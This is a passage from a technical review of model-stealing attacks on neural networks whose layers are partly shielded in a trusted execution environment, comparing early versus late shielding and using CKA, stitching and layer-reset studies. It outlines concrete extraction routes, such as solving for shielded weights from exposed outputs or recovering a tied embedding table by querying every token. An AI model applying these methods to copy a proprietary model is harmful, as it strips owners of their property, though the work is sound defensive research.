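Several of the differences are also too small to trust. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the attack accuracy varies between runs, but their tables allow a rough check. An attacker who steals an unshielded model has an exact copy of the victim model, so both should have the same accuracy. Yet for ResNet18 on UTKFace, the stolen model is listed at 90.78% in one table and the victim at 86.97% in another, a gap of 3.81 points. In five of the 12 cases, the difference between shielding the last layer and shielding the first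 four layers was smaller than that gap. Of the other seven, shielding the last layer worked better in four and shielding the first four layers worked better in three.

Most of the success of shielding the early layers comes from AlexNet. Without AlexNet, the average share is 0.04 for the first four layers and 0.09 for the last layer. The first four layers make up half of AlexNet but a quarter or less of the other two networks, and in Yosinski and colleagues' experiment on a network of the same type as AlexNet, transfer had already started to worsen at layer 3.

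That explanation looks weaker once two larger networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, are included. Shielding their first four layers did better in six of eight cases. When Li and colleagues average all 20 cases in the journal version of the study, the order reverses, with 4.27 times the baseline for the last layer and 4.10 for the first four.

The reversal depends on one odd result, ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, where the attacker reached 86.28% with the last layer shielded but only 30.88% with the first four shielded. Without this case, the averages are 4.12 for the last layer and 4.18 for the first four, so the order reverses again. On the other four networks, the attacker reached at least 63% on CIFAR-10 with the first four layers shielded. Shielding 1% of the weights also cut the attack to 14.31% on the same ResNet34, but left the attacker with at least 65% on the others. The attacker's training may sometimes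 have failed on this model for reasons that have little to do with which layers were missing.

The better choice depended more consistently on the dataset. Shielding the last layer did better in all five CIFAR-100 cases, while shielding the first four layers did better in 11 of the other 15. This makes sense if the attacker has to relearn the last layer from labels, because CIFAR-100 has only about five for each class. The defenders' argument that labels are scarce therefore has some truth in it, but even on CIFAR-100, shielding the last layer gave an average of only 17% of the protection of full shielding, compared with 5% on the other datasets.

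### Substitution at one end, relearning at the other

Shielding the first four layers tests something different from shielding the last layer, because the attacker can replace the first four with public layers but has to learn the last, which has no public substitute.

The results for the first four layers therefore show how well public layers can replace hidden ones when the attacker trains the whole copy afterwards. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, replacing the first four layers lowered the attacker's accuracy by 0.59 percentage points, as expected from the transfer experiments. On AlexNet, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points, either because public layers were worse substitutes there or because a few hundred labels were not enough to adapt them.

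Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *MirrorNet*, tested relearning more directly. They trained LeNet-5, a small early image network, on CIFAR-10, then replaced its final layer with one of random weights. Retraining on 1% of the dataset restored the network's original accuracy within 20 passes through that data. Yosinski and colleagues' control had left open how many examples such retraining takes, and about 500 were enough for this small network.

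LeNet-5 is an easy target, though. In its usual modern form, the last layer has 850 parameters, against 5,130 for ResNet18 with ten classes. LeNet-5 was also designed for handwritten digits and is not very accurate on colour photographs, so there was less accuracy to recover, and Liu and colleagues don't give the accuracy figures. When Zhang and colleagues attacked five larger networks on CIFAR-10 with the last layer shielded, the copies were still 2 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the unshielded models.

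The comparison may also overstate how well shielding early layers works, because the attacker trained only on labels. As with SOLID, the output of shielded early layers leaves the TEE, whereas only the label leaves when the TEE runs the last layer. Liu and colleagues warn that exposing the early layers' output makes retraining easier.

Li and colleagues describe how an attacker could use the exposed output. If the TEE shields a single linear layer, the attacker can solve for its weights. For example, if a first layer processes patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, each of its filters has 27 weights and an offset, so 28 sufficiently varied patches determine the filter exactly. One picture of 32 × 32 pixels contains about 900 patches. If the TEE shields several layers with non-linear functions between them, the attacker can't solve for the weights but can train a replacement to reproduce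 the output.

An owner can prevent this by masking the output, as TEESlice does, but masking works only if the next step outside the TEE is linear. The attack might also fail, since a similar one failed against the hidden early layers in SOLID's tests. Zhang and colleagues did not try the attack, so their figures for early shielding show what a thief can do without looking at the exposed features.

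### How much of the network an owner would have to shield

One or four layers are a small part of most networks, and an owner could shield more. Zhang and colleagues therefore shielded more and more layers, starting from one end of each network, and repeated the attack until its accuracy was close to the black-box baseline. They measured the burden on the TEE as the percentage of the model's arithmetic it has to do.

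The owner had to shield an average of 82.13% of the arithmetic when starting from the output and 94.88% when starting from the input. Only shielding the whole network was enough in 8 of the 12 cases that started from the output and 11 of the 12 that started from the input.

Late shielding is cheaper by this measure, but it saves little. Zhang and colleagues put the TEE's speed at about a thirtieth of the GPU's. If the GPU could run the whole model in 1 second, the TEE would take 30. With 82.13% of the work in the TEE, the total is

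$$0.8213 \times 30 + 0.1787 \times 1 \approx 24.8 \text{ seconds}$$

which is only 17% faster than shielding everything, before counting the time to move data between the two. With 94.88% in the TEE, the saving is about 5%.

Most of the exceptions were on UTKFace. ResNet18 needed 37.46% starting from the output or 38.55% starting from the input, and VGG16 needed 69.23% starting from the output. This may be partly because the task has only four classes and the black-box baseline is already above 45%, so shielding doesn't have to reduce the attacker's accuracy as far.

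Which end is better to shield can depend on how much of the network the owner can shield. For AlexNet on STL10, shielding a few layers worked better at the input end, with a share of 0.12 for the first four layers and only 0.02 for the last layer. But to reach the baseline, the owner had to shield the whole network when starting from the input, and only 39.44% of the arithmetic when starting from the output. AlexNet on UTKFace shows the same reversal.

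In eight cases, the owner had to shield even the layers nearest the input. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest late-layer argument, which says that exposing generic early layers does the owner no harm. Either fine-tuning had given those layers something that the public versions lacked, or the baseline was too noisy for the test. Noise is plausible because two versions of an attack on the same TEESlice model differed by more than ten points. If the baseline can vary that much, an owner could seem to need to shield the whole network when shielding most of it would be enough.

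### Layers, weights and arithmetic

Counting layers and counting arithmetic can make the same shielded set look cheap or expensive, and neither measures how much secret material it contains. A convolutional layer slides its filters across the image and reuses the same weights at every position. With $c_{\text{in}}$ input channels, $c_{\text{out}}$ output channels, filters of $k \times k$ and an output of $h \times w$ positions, it has

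$$k^2 \, c_{\text{in}} \, c_{\text{out}} \text{ weights} \qquad \text{and performs} \qquad 2 \, k^2 \, c_{\text{in}} \, c_{\text{out}} \, h \, w \text{ operations}$$

Early layers have many positions and few channels, while late layers have few positions and many channels. An early ResNet18 layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights. It performs about 231 million operations on a map of 56 × 56 positions. The last layer for CIFAR-100 has 51,200 weights but performs only 102,400 operations, because it uses each weight once. The early layer therefore needs more than 2,000 times as much arithmetic, even though it has fewer weights.

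Shielding late layers would therefore add little delay even in a slow TEE, but it might be difficult in a TEE with little memory, because the layers' weights have to fit inside it.

Late shielding also failed when it covered more than the last layer. Sun and colleagues shielded four layers at each end of ResNet18, and shielding the last four did not stop the attack. Those four layers held most of the weights, while TensorShield's much smaller selection worked, which is evidence against explaining protection by the number of hidden weights.

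### Whether the attacker was strong enough

The black-box baseline, where the TEE shields every layer, is surprisingly low. An attacker who started from a public ResNet34 and had up to about 500 labels reached 12.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. With VGG19, the attacker reached 10.90%. If public models offer features that suit many tasks, 50 labels per class should have been enough to do much better. The pre-trained model gave the attacker almost no advantage here, although *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good (2025)*, a study of how researchers design and evaluate model-stealing attacks, cites evidence that starting from one gives a significant advantage.

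Perhaps the training settings suited this attack badly. A better attacker would raise the baseline, which could make partial shielding look more useful. Suppose the true baseline for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 were 50% instead of 15.41%, while the attack on the model with a shielded last layer stayed at 70.11%. The protected share would rise from 0.17 to

$$\frac{81.63 - 70.11}{81.63 - 50} \approx 0.36$$

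The owner would also need to shield less of the network to reach the baseline. However, better training would probably help the attacker against partly shielded models too. The figures are good evidence that shielding one layer or the first four leaves a model easy to copy, since a stronger attacker could only make copying easier, but they are weaker evidence that an owner has to shield 82% or 95% of the arithmetic.

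### When the owner is protecting something else

An attacker may want a copy of a model in order to fool the original. The attacker can make small changes to a picture until the copy misclassifies it, then show the altered picture to the victim model. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a standard method. With the last layer shielded, at least 95% of such pictures fooled the victim in each of the 12 main cases, compared with 7% to 26% when the TEE shielded everything. This includes AlexNet on CIFAR-100, where shielding the last layer had reduced the copy's accuracy the most. We can't compare this with early shielding, because the published figures for the first four layers are identical to those in the table of how often the copy and the victim agree. One of the two columns must be a mistake.

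Membership inference gives late layers a much clearer advantage. Reducing that attack to guessing required shielding an average of 16.51% of the arithmetic when starting from the output end, compared with 68.46% when starting from the input end. This fits the evidence that led DarkneTZ to shield late layers. However, shielding only the last layer was not enough here, because the attacker used a public model, which the attacker in DarkneTZ's tests did not. With only that layer shielded, the attacker averaged about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sun and colleagues found that shielding only the last layer was often enough for simple networks but not for more complex ones.

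### Replications and a decisive experiment

The closest thing to an independent replication is the 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, who work at different universities from Zhang and colleagues. It included two networks and one dataset that were not in the original comparison. Neither shielding early layers nor shielding late layers worked as a general defence, and the amount of shielding needed again varied widely between models and datasets. But the study used the same kind of attack and the same limit on queries, so any weakness in that attack would affect both studies. The results support the finding that neither approach is safe, but they don't support ranking one above the other.

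Wei and colleagues' 2026 test of partly shielding the first two layers supports the same conclusion. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference (2026)*, a systematic review, describes Zhang and colleagues' comparison and the limitations it found in earlier defences, but doesn't add another measurement.

A better experiment would vary the attacker's starting weights. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* complains that papers often omit whether the victim or the copy started from pre-trained weights, and lists partial model stealing among its open questions. The conflicting results for language models show how much this omission can matter. An experimenter could settle most of the question in five steps:

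1. Fine-tune several image networks and language models from public models, and keep the public weights.
2. In each network, shield a block at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. Choose blocks with equal numbers of weights, then repeat with blocks that take equal amounts of arithmetic.
3. Attack each model twice, filling the gap once with public weights and once with random ones.
4. Vary the number of queries from a few dozen to tens of thousands, and let the attacker use any features that leave the TEE.
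5. Tune the training separately for every attack, including the black-box one, and repeat each attack enough times to show how much the results vary.

The third step would separate the two explanations. If an attacker who initializes a shielded early block with public weights does well, and one who initializes it with random weights does badly, then the block is hard to relearn but easy to replace with the public version. Shielding it would then help only an owner whose model has no public ancestor. If both attackers do badly, the early block is worth shielding even in a fine-tuned model. For the last layer, the two should do about equally well, because neither has a public layer that fits the task. The number of queries they need would show how much protection that layer provides.

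## Does a generic layer have a usable public substitute?

A public layer can be as generic as the hidden one and detect the same features, yet not work in the victim model because its channels are in a different order. Suppose the victim's first layer detects vertical edges in its first channel and horizontal edges in its second, while the public layer does the reverse. If the attacker uses the public layer with their copy of the victim's second layer, the second layer will process vertical edges as horizontal ones and vice versa.

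Transfer experiments do not reveal this problem, because the new late layers can adapt to whatever order the features come in. But an attacker facing hidden early layers wants to keep the victim's exposed late layers, so the public layer has to supply the right features in a form those layers can use.

### How researchers score the similarity of two layers

Two layers with very different weights can do the same job, so researchers usually compare activations, the numbers a layer produces. They run the same *n* images through both networks and make a table for each layer, with a row for every image and a column for every neuron.

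Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares the two tables as follows:

1. In each table, find the combinations of neurons that vary most from image to image. Keep enough of them to account for nearly all the variation, often 99%, and drop the rest as noise.
2. Find the weighted sum of features from one layer and the weighted sum from the other that correlate most strongly. Then find the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continue.
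3. Average the correlations.

An average of 1 means that a linear formula converts what was kept of one layer into what was kept of the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argue in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that allowing any reversible linear formula gives too much freedom. They prove that such a score cannot distinguish between layers with at least as many neurons as there are images, provided the activations are varied enough. With 500 images and 512 neurons, for example, the score would be meaningless. Dropping the small components, as SVCCA does, reduces the problem.

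They recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which compares how the two layers place the images relative to one another. Let *X* and *Y* be the two tables after subtracting each column's average. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Non-linear versions exist, but in practice researchers almost always use the linear one, according to *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025).

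Take four images and a layer with two neurons. The last column contains the same activations after a quarter turn.

| Image | Original layer | Rotated layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| B | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| C | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| D | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Here $X^\top X$ has 8 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √(64 + 4) = √68. The rotated layer gives the same size. The entries of $Y^\top X$ are 8, −2 and two zeros, and their squares add up to 68. CKA is therefore 68 / (√68 × √68) = 1, the maximum.

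Suppose the next layer uses only the first number to tell A from B. The original layer gives it 2 and −2, but the rotated layer gives it 0 for both images, so it can't tell them apart. The two layers are therefore not interchangeable, even though their representations have the highest possible CKA similarity.

This holds for any rotation, because rotating a table leaves its size unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues chose a score with this property on purpose. Reordering a layer's neurons is a special case of rotation, and there is no reason to expect two networks trained from different random starts to have their neurons in the same order. A score that penalised reordering would miss features the networks share. The score is sensible for testing whether networks learn the same features, but it doesn't show whether a particular layer will fit the rest of a network, which is what an attacker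 needs to know.

The 2025 distillation paper also uses 1 − CKA as a training loss, to make a small network's features match those of a larger one. An attacker could train a replacement layer this way on recorded activations and reach a perfect CKA score, yet the layer's outputs could still be rotated relative to the original's and so not fit the exposed layers.

### Similarity at different depths

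Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten networks with the same ten-layer architecture, each trained on CIFAR-10 from a different random start. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in each of the other networks. With CKA, this was the layer at the same depth 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA.

They then compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. The early layers were similar and the late ones were not. Untrained networks scored much lower, so the similarity came from training. This agrees with the transfer experiments, but it is weak evidence about a more unusual task because both datasets consist of small everyday photographs.

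Medical images are a harder test. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, fine-tuned public ImageNet models on about 250,000 photographs of the retina and 223,000 chest X-rays. They compared these with networks trained from random weights, and scored the layers with a version of SVCCA adapted to large convolutional layers. For ResNet-50, the average similarities were:

| Part of the network | Two networks fine-tuned from the same public weights | Two networks trained from different random weights |
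|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.865 | 0.647 |
| Block 1 | 0.559 | 0.369 |
| Block 2 | 0.421 | 0.277 |
| Block 3 | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| Block 4 | 0.313 | 0.276 |

If fine-tuning had kept the public features, the two fine-tuned networks would have stayed alike. In the first layer, their similarity score was 0.22 higher than that of the randomly started pair. In the last block the gap was only 0.04, so little remained of their shared starting point. Raghu and colleagues conclude that meaningful reuse of public features occurs only in the first two layers or blocks. SVCCA performed poorly in the ten-network test, which is a reason for caution, but comparing the two columns within a row is safer than comparing scores at different depths.

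This suggests that a public model's late layers, even those before the final scoring layer, are poor substitutes for the ones in an owner's medical model. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification* (2021) also used SVCCA and reached the related conclusion that reusing and fine-tuning the late layers may be unnecessary for medical tasks.

But the public weights also helped by being a suitable size. With 10,000 retinal images, ResNet-50 scored 94.8% when it started from public weights and 93.3% when it started from random ones. The score is the chance that the model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. Raghu and colleagues also tried random weights with the same average and spread as the public weights in each layer. These contained no learned features, yet the network reached 94.4%, so about three-quarters of the gain came from the size of the weights. An attack can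 therefore do better with public weights than with ordinary random ones even when the public features are useless.

The first layer is so generic that an attacker might not need to download a public one. Raghu and colleagues filled it with Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges and that anyone can generate from a formula. The rest of the network then learned as fast as it did with the public first layer. But the rest of the network was learning from scratch on a large dataset, so it could adapt to the filters. Late layers copied from a victim's model might not work with the filters at all.

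Running transfer experiments for many tasks takes a lot of computation, so it would help if similarity scores could replace them. Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018) tested this in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*. Their networks had four hidden layers and computed the electric potential around a charge in a square box. Each network learned the potential for one charge position, and each position was a separate task. They measured a layer's specificity by how much lower its SVCCA similarity was between networks trained on different positions than between networks trained on the same position.

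For the check, they copied the first layers of a network trained with the charge in the centre, froze them, and trained the remaining layers for a charge nearer the edge. They divided the resulting error by the error of a control in which the task stayed the same. The ratio was about 5 with one or two layers copied and about 100,000 with all four. They count the first two layers as general, within the uncertainty. With three layers copied, the ratio fell from about 64 in networks 8 neurons wide to about 18 in networks 16 wide. SVCCA ranked the layers in the same order of generality and also showed the third layer becoming more general as the networks got wider. Computing the SVCCA scores took about 15 minutes, compared with hundreds of hours for the transfer experiments.

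The agreement is good evidence that similarity can rank layers by how generic they are, at least in small networks with unlimited noise-free data. Similarity is much less useful for predicting how well a substitute will perform. At width 16, the third layer was only about 2% less similar across tasks than within a single task, yet copying it multiplied the error by 18. Like Yosinski and colleagues, Magill and colleagues retrained the later layers every time, so they did not test whether a copied layer works with existing later layers.

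### How CKA can mislead

CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the ones the task depends on. In the four-image example, suppose a public layer outputs only the first number. It gives C and D identical values, so no later layer can tell them apart. Its CKA with the original layer is still 64 / (8 × √68), or about 0.97, even though it is useless as a substitute if the victim model's only task is to tell C from D.

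A single outlying image can also dominate the CKA score. Suppose two layers have one neuron each, and on four images one gives 1, −1, 1, −1 and the other gives 1, 1, −1, −1. These outputs are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. If both layers give 10 on a fifth image, CKA rises to about 0.91. An outlier can also lower the score. If both layers give 1, −1, 1, −1, CKA is 1, but adding an image on which one gives 0 and the other gives 10 reduces it to about 0.05, although the layers still agree on the other four images. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari and colleagues, 2022) formally analyses the score's sensitivity.

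*RL's Razor* (2025) describes a variant that counts only pairs of images that are near neighbours in both networks. This should reduce the influence of distant outliers, but a rotated layer would still get a perfect score, because rotation doesn't change which images are neighbours.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes more problems with CKA. Adding a thousand random features to a layer lowers its CKA, even though a later layer could ignore them. Shuffling the positions in every image's feature map in the same way leaves CKA unchanged but destroys the spatial layout that a convolutional layer needs. CKA is also symmetric, so it can't show that one layer would be a good replacement for another but not vice versa.

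Differences in architecture can lower the score too. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA may underestimate the similarity of layers of different types. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), both CKA and SVCCA grouped networks by architecture even when the networks had learned the same task. An owner who compares the victim with a public model that has a different architecture could therefore get a low score and wrongly conclude that the public layers are no threat.

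### Joining two networks with a stitching layer

Model stitching directly tests whether the early layers of one network fit the late layers of another. It joins them through a small trained layer and measures how well the combined network performs. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015.

Let *A* be the network that supplies the late layers, and let *r* be the early layers of another network. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty at layer ℓ as

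$$\text{penalty}_\ell(r; A) = \min_{s} \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ r) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

Here $A_{>\ell}$ is everything in *A* after layer ℓ, *s* is the stitching layer, the circles mean each part feeds the next, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the task error. Training changes only *s*. If *A* makes 6% errors and the stitched network makes 8%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

The stitching layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. For image networks, Bansal and colleagues used a 1 × 1 convolution, which replaces each channel with a weighted sum of all the channels at the same position. It can undo the quarter turn in the four-image example or put swapped edge detectors back in order, but it can't add a missing feature. As a check, they stitched random, untrained early layers to trained late ones, and the penalty was high, especially when the join was far from the input.

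Trained networks did far better. Two networks that differed only in random initialization, or that were trained on separate sets of images, could be joined at any depth with a penalty of at most about 3 points. This held for several convolutional networks and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. CKA for these pairs varied widely and could be as low as 0.

Another experiment joined early layers from ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels to late layers from one trained with labels. The penalty was at most about 5 points. For a pair of smaller networks on CIFAR-10, it was at most 3 points, even though CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. A middling CKA score therefore doesn't show that a layer is safe from substitution.

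For an attacker, *A* is the victim model and *r* comes from a public one. Bansal and colleagues came closest to testing a public model trained for another purpose when they used a donor network that had learned only to separate animals from objects. They joined its early layers to a network that sorts the same CIFAR-10 pictures into ten categories. The donor's first half worked as well as the one it replaced. This still held when they randomised half the donor's training labels, but not when they randomised all of them. Lenc and Vedaldi had also found that some early layers of a network trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, were compatible with AlexNet.

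This supports treating generic layers as replaceable in roughly the first half of an image network, provided the attacker can train a stitching layer. That layer has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights between two 64-channel layers and 262,144 between two 512-channel layers. Bansal and colleagues trained theirs on the full training set, whereas an attacker with fewer than 500 labels from CIFAR-10 has much less data.

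But the attacker may not need labels. When the hidden layers are at the start of the network, their output leaves the TEE unless the owner masks it. The attacker can run images through both the public layers and the victim, record both sets of activations, and solve for the stitching layer by least squares. Each output channel has 64 unknown weights, and each position in the feature map gives one equation. A 32 × 32 map gives 1,024 equations, so a few images should be plenty. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares matching the activations directly with training the layer on the task. Direct matching has the disadvantage of fitting every feature, including those the late layers hardly use.

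Public layers can even be better than the ones they replace. Accuracy improved when Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with early layers trained on 25,000. Early layers trained on only 5,000 images did about as well as the others when the join was in the first few layers, but much worse when it was in the middle.

They then trained a network on 5,000 images, froze its first three and last three layers, and trained the rest on the whole dataset. The result was within 2 percentage points of a network trained entirely on the whole dataset. This suggests that the middle layers of this network needed the most data, and that a tenth of the data was enough for the layers at both ends. An attacker with few queries might therefore find a hidden middle block harder to relearn than a block at either end. Five thousand images is still ten times the usual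 query limit, so the result is only a hint, but it's a reason to include middle blocks in any comparison of what to shield.

### Features specific to a task, and features specific to one network

The stitching results distinguish two meanings of "specific". A feature can be specific to a task, like a detector of cracked solder joints, or specific to one trained network, so that another network trained on the same task would not have it in the same form. Transfer experiments measure specificity to a task, but specificity to a network can stop an attacker from using a public layer even when the public model was trained for exactly the owner's task.

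Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, suggest that layers in image networks go from generic to network-specific with depth. They altered pictures so that one network's features at a chosen layer looked like those of another category, then showed the pictures to a network of a different design. This fooled the second network most often when they targeted a layer well before the first network's output. When the first network was DenseNet-121, which has 121 layers, targeting the best layer made the second network give the intended wrong answer 34% of the time on average. They propose that the layers up to this point capture the categories themselves, and that later layers process them in a way specific to the network. This is only a hypothesis, because other factors may also affect how well targeting a layer fools another network.

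The low stitching penalties suggest that much of the difference between networks is just in how their features are arranged, which a single linear layer can convert. But Bansal and colleagues mostly joined networks with similar architectures, and they warn that stitching different architectures together is tricky.

A fine-tuned victim is easier to attack than one trained from scratch, because fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder the neurons. The attack on ShadowNet depended on this. It probably also explains why an attacker can use public early layers in place of a fine-tuned VGG16's own, without a stitching layer, and lose so little accuracy. Training from scratch gives some protection because the arrangement of the features is private, but an attacker who can see the hidden layers' output may be able to undo that arrangement with a few images.

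### Resetting one layer at a time

Some layers may not need a good substitute. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained a network, replaced one layer's weights with either their values from before training or fresh random values, and measured the error without retraining. In the 2022 published version, they call a layer robust if the network still works after the reset and critical if it doesn't.

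In a simple network with three hidden layers that reads handwritten digits, replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting a layer to the values it had before training did serious damage only in the first layer. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers were also sensitive to this reset, while resetting the late layers had little effect.

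The pattern was different in ResNets. These consist of blocks, each with a shortcut that carries its input past the block's own layers. The critical layers were spread through the network, with the sensitive ones towards the start of each group of blocks. For the other blocks, resetting one at a time had these effects:

| Network | Dataset | Error, all layers trained | Average error, one block reset |
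|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% |
| ResNet152 | CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% |

These resets used the blocks' own starting values, but blocks that could be reset with little loss of accuracy could also be given fresh random weights with little loss. An owner who shielded one such block of a ResNet152 would gain almost nothing, even if no public model had a block like it, because the network barely uses what the block learned. An attacker could replace the block with random weights and lose less than a percentage point of accuracy, without sending any queries.

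The location of the sensitive layers also agrees with TensorShield's high score for a tensor at the start of a layer group in ResNet18. A block there changes the size of the feature map and has no shortcut that passes its input through unchanged.

Hiding a run of neighbouring blocks could protect a model even if hiding any one of them would not. When Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset all the individually robust blocks of a ResNet152 at once, the network performed badly. It performed much better when they chose about half of its layers more carefully and reset those, for instance every other block.

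For the plain networks, the reset results are harder to apply to an attack. An attacker normally doesn't know a layer's random starting values, so it doesn't help them that late VGG layers can be reset to those values with little harm. A fine-tuned model, however, starts from public weights. Resetting one of its layers is the same as the attacker's first step, which is to substitute the public layer for the hidden one before any training. There is no reason to expect the VGG pattern to hold for fine-tuned models, since their early layers are already good edge detectors at the start.

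A critical layer is not necessarily worth shielding either, since it may be as easy to relearn as the tunnel layers were to replace. How far a layer's weights moved during training was also a poor guide to how critical it was. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) summarizes the finding that in image classifiers, the weights of late layers often changed a lot, yet restoring their earlier values did little harm. An owner who shields the layers that changed most during fine-tuning could likewise choose layers that matter little.

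### A measurement that would predict the attack

An owner who wants to know whether a set of layers *S* has a public substitute could combine stitching with resetting. Put the public model's layers in the place of *S*, leave the victim's other layers alone, and measure the accuracy. Then add a stitching layer wherever a public layer meets one of the victim's, fit it using only what an attacker could collect from *q* queries, and measure again. The useful number is

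$$\text{penalty}_q(S) = A_{\text{victim}} - A_q(S)$$

where $A_q(S)$ is the accuracy of the joined network, and *q* = 0 means that there is no stitching layer.

If the penalty is already small at *q* = 0, the public layers fit without adjustment and shielding *S* achieves nothing. If the penalty starts high and drops after a few queries, the public model had the right features but arranged them differently from the victim. Suppose a victim with 90% accuracy falls to 30% with public layers in *S* and recovers to 88% with a stitching layer fitted on 50 images. CKA could be high both in this case and when the layers fit immediately, so it would not distinguish the two.

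If the penalty stays high, the public model offers no good substitute, but the attacker might still relearn the layers. To find out, the owner has to let the replacement layers train too, which makes the test the same as the full attack. The number of queries matters even more here, because a test with unlimited data would make almost any hidden layer look replaceable. Bansal and colleagues found that, with all the training data, retraining every late layer could give good results even on top of random early layers.

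None of these studies compared stitching penalties with the success of attacks on partly shielded models. The nearest evidence comes from TensorShield, where a shortened simulation predicted the outcome of the full attack well. The owner should also try more than one public model, because a network trained on more data may supply better layers than the one the victim came from.

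## Do transformers run from general to specific?

Most of the evidence that early layers are generic and late layers task-specific comes from convolutional image networks. Transformers follow this pattern only partly. The last layers of a language model are specialised for predicting the next token, but nearly every public language model does the same task. The features that help most with other tasks are usually in the middle layers, and some late layers add so little that a thief can leave them out.

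### A running sum

A transformer layer adds its result to its input, so the numbers for each token form a running sum. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, write it as

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the token's embedding, a list of numbers the model looks up in a table with one row per token. The term *f* is what a layer with weights θ adds.

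Neighbouring layers therefore look alike whatever they have learned. If the sum is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0.5, 1), the result is (10.5, 1), which points only about 5 degrees away from the original.

The effect tends to grow with depth. Suppose the embedding and every layer's contribution have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. The sum then has length √ℓ when it reaches the ℓth layer, so the 4th layer's contribution is half as long as the sum it is added to, and the 64th layer's is an eighth as long. Late layers could learn to add more, but *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that most models train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages this. *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises a related explanation, in which the usual way of rescaling each layer's input makes the deepest layers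 do little more than pass the sum along.

The easiest way for an attacker to replace a hidden transformer layer may therefore be to skip it and pass the sum unchanged to the next layer. This requires no public model and no queries. ResNets have similar shortcuts, and resetting most single blocks in them also did little harm.

### One table for both ends

After the last layer, a language model uses a second table to score every token in the vocabulary. Some models use the embedding table for this as well, a practice called weight tying. If $E_t$ is the row for token *t*, its score is

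$$z_t = E_t \cdot x^{(L)}$$

leaving out a rescaling step. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommended tying because it improved predictions and made models smaller. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the models that still do it, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among those that don't. Tying is now mainly a habit of smaller models, which are also the ones an owner is most likely to put on a phone.

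A tied model uses the same table for its input and output layers, so hiding the output layer achieves nothing if that table is exposed at the input. This rules out one of the better forms of late shielding. In the TransLinkGuard tests, hiding the last layer of LLaMA2-7B together with its output layer worked well on mathematics, but LLaMA2-7B has separate tables for input and output.

An owner who hides the table at both ends would have to shield the first layer too. If that layer runs outside the TEE, the attacker can feed in every token in the vocabulary and record the vectors the TEE sends out, which are the rows of the table. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this would take 16 prompts of 2,000 tokens.

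The tables can also be large. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that in the Pythia family of research models, which has separate input and output tables, they make up over 73.4% of the smallest model's weights and about 9.2% at 2.8 billion weights. It also finds that a shared table ends up closer to the output tables of comparable untied models than to their input tables. The first weights a tied model applies to a token are therefore shaped mainly by the need to produce output, which doesn't fit well with the idea that specialisation increases steadily with depth.

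### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared four ViTs with two ResNets, using CKA to score the similarity of every pair of layers. The networks were trained mostly on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. The ResNets' early and late layers formed separate groups with lower similarity between them, while in the ViTs similarity was high between almost all layers, including early and late ones.

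The running sum explains much of this similarity. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without shortcuts in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. Yet removing the shortcuts from a middle block lowered performance by only 4%. High similarity between early and late layers mostly shows that the sum carries old information forward, not that the late layers are as generic as the early ones or that a thief could swap one for the other.

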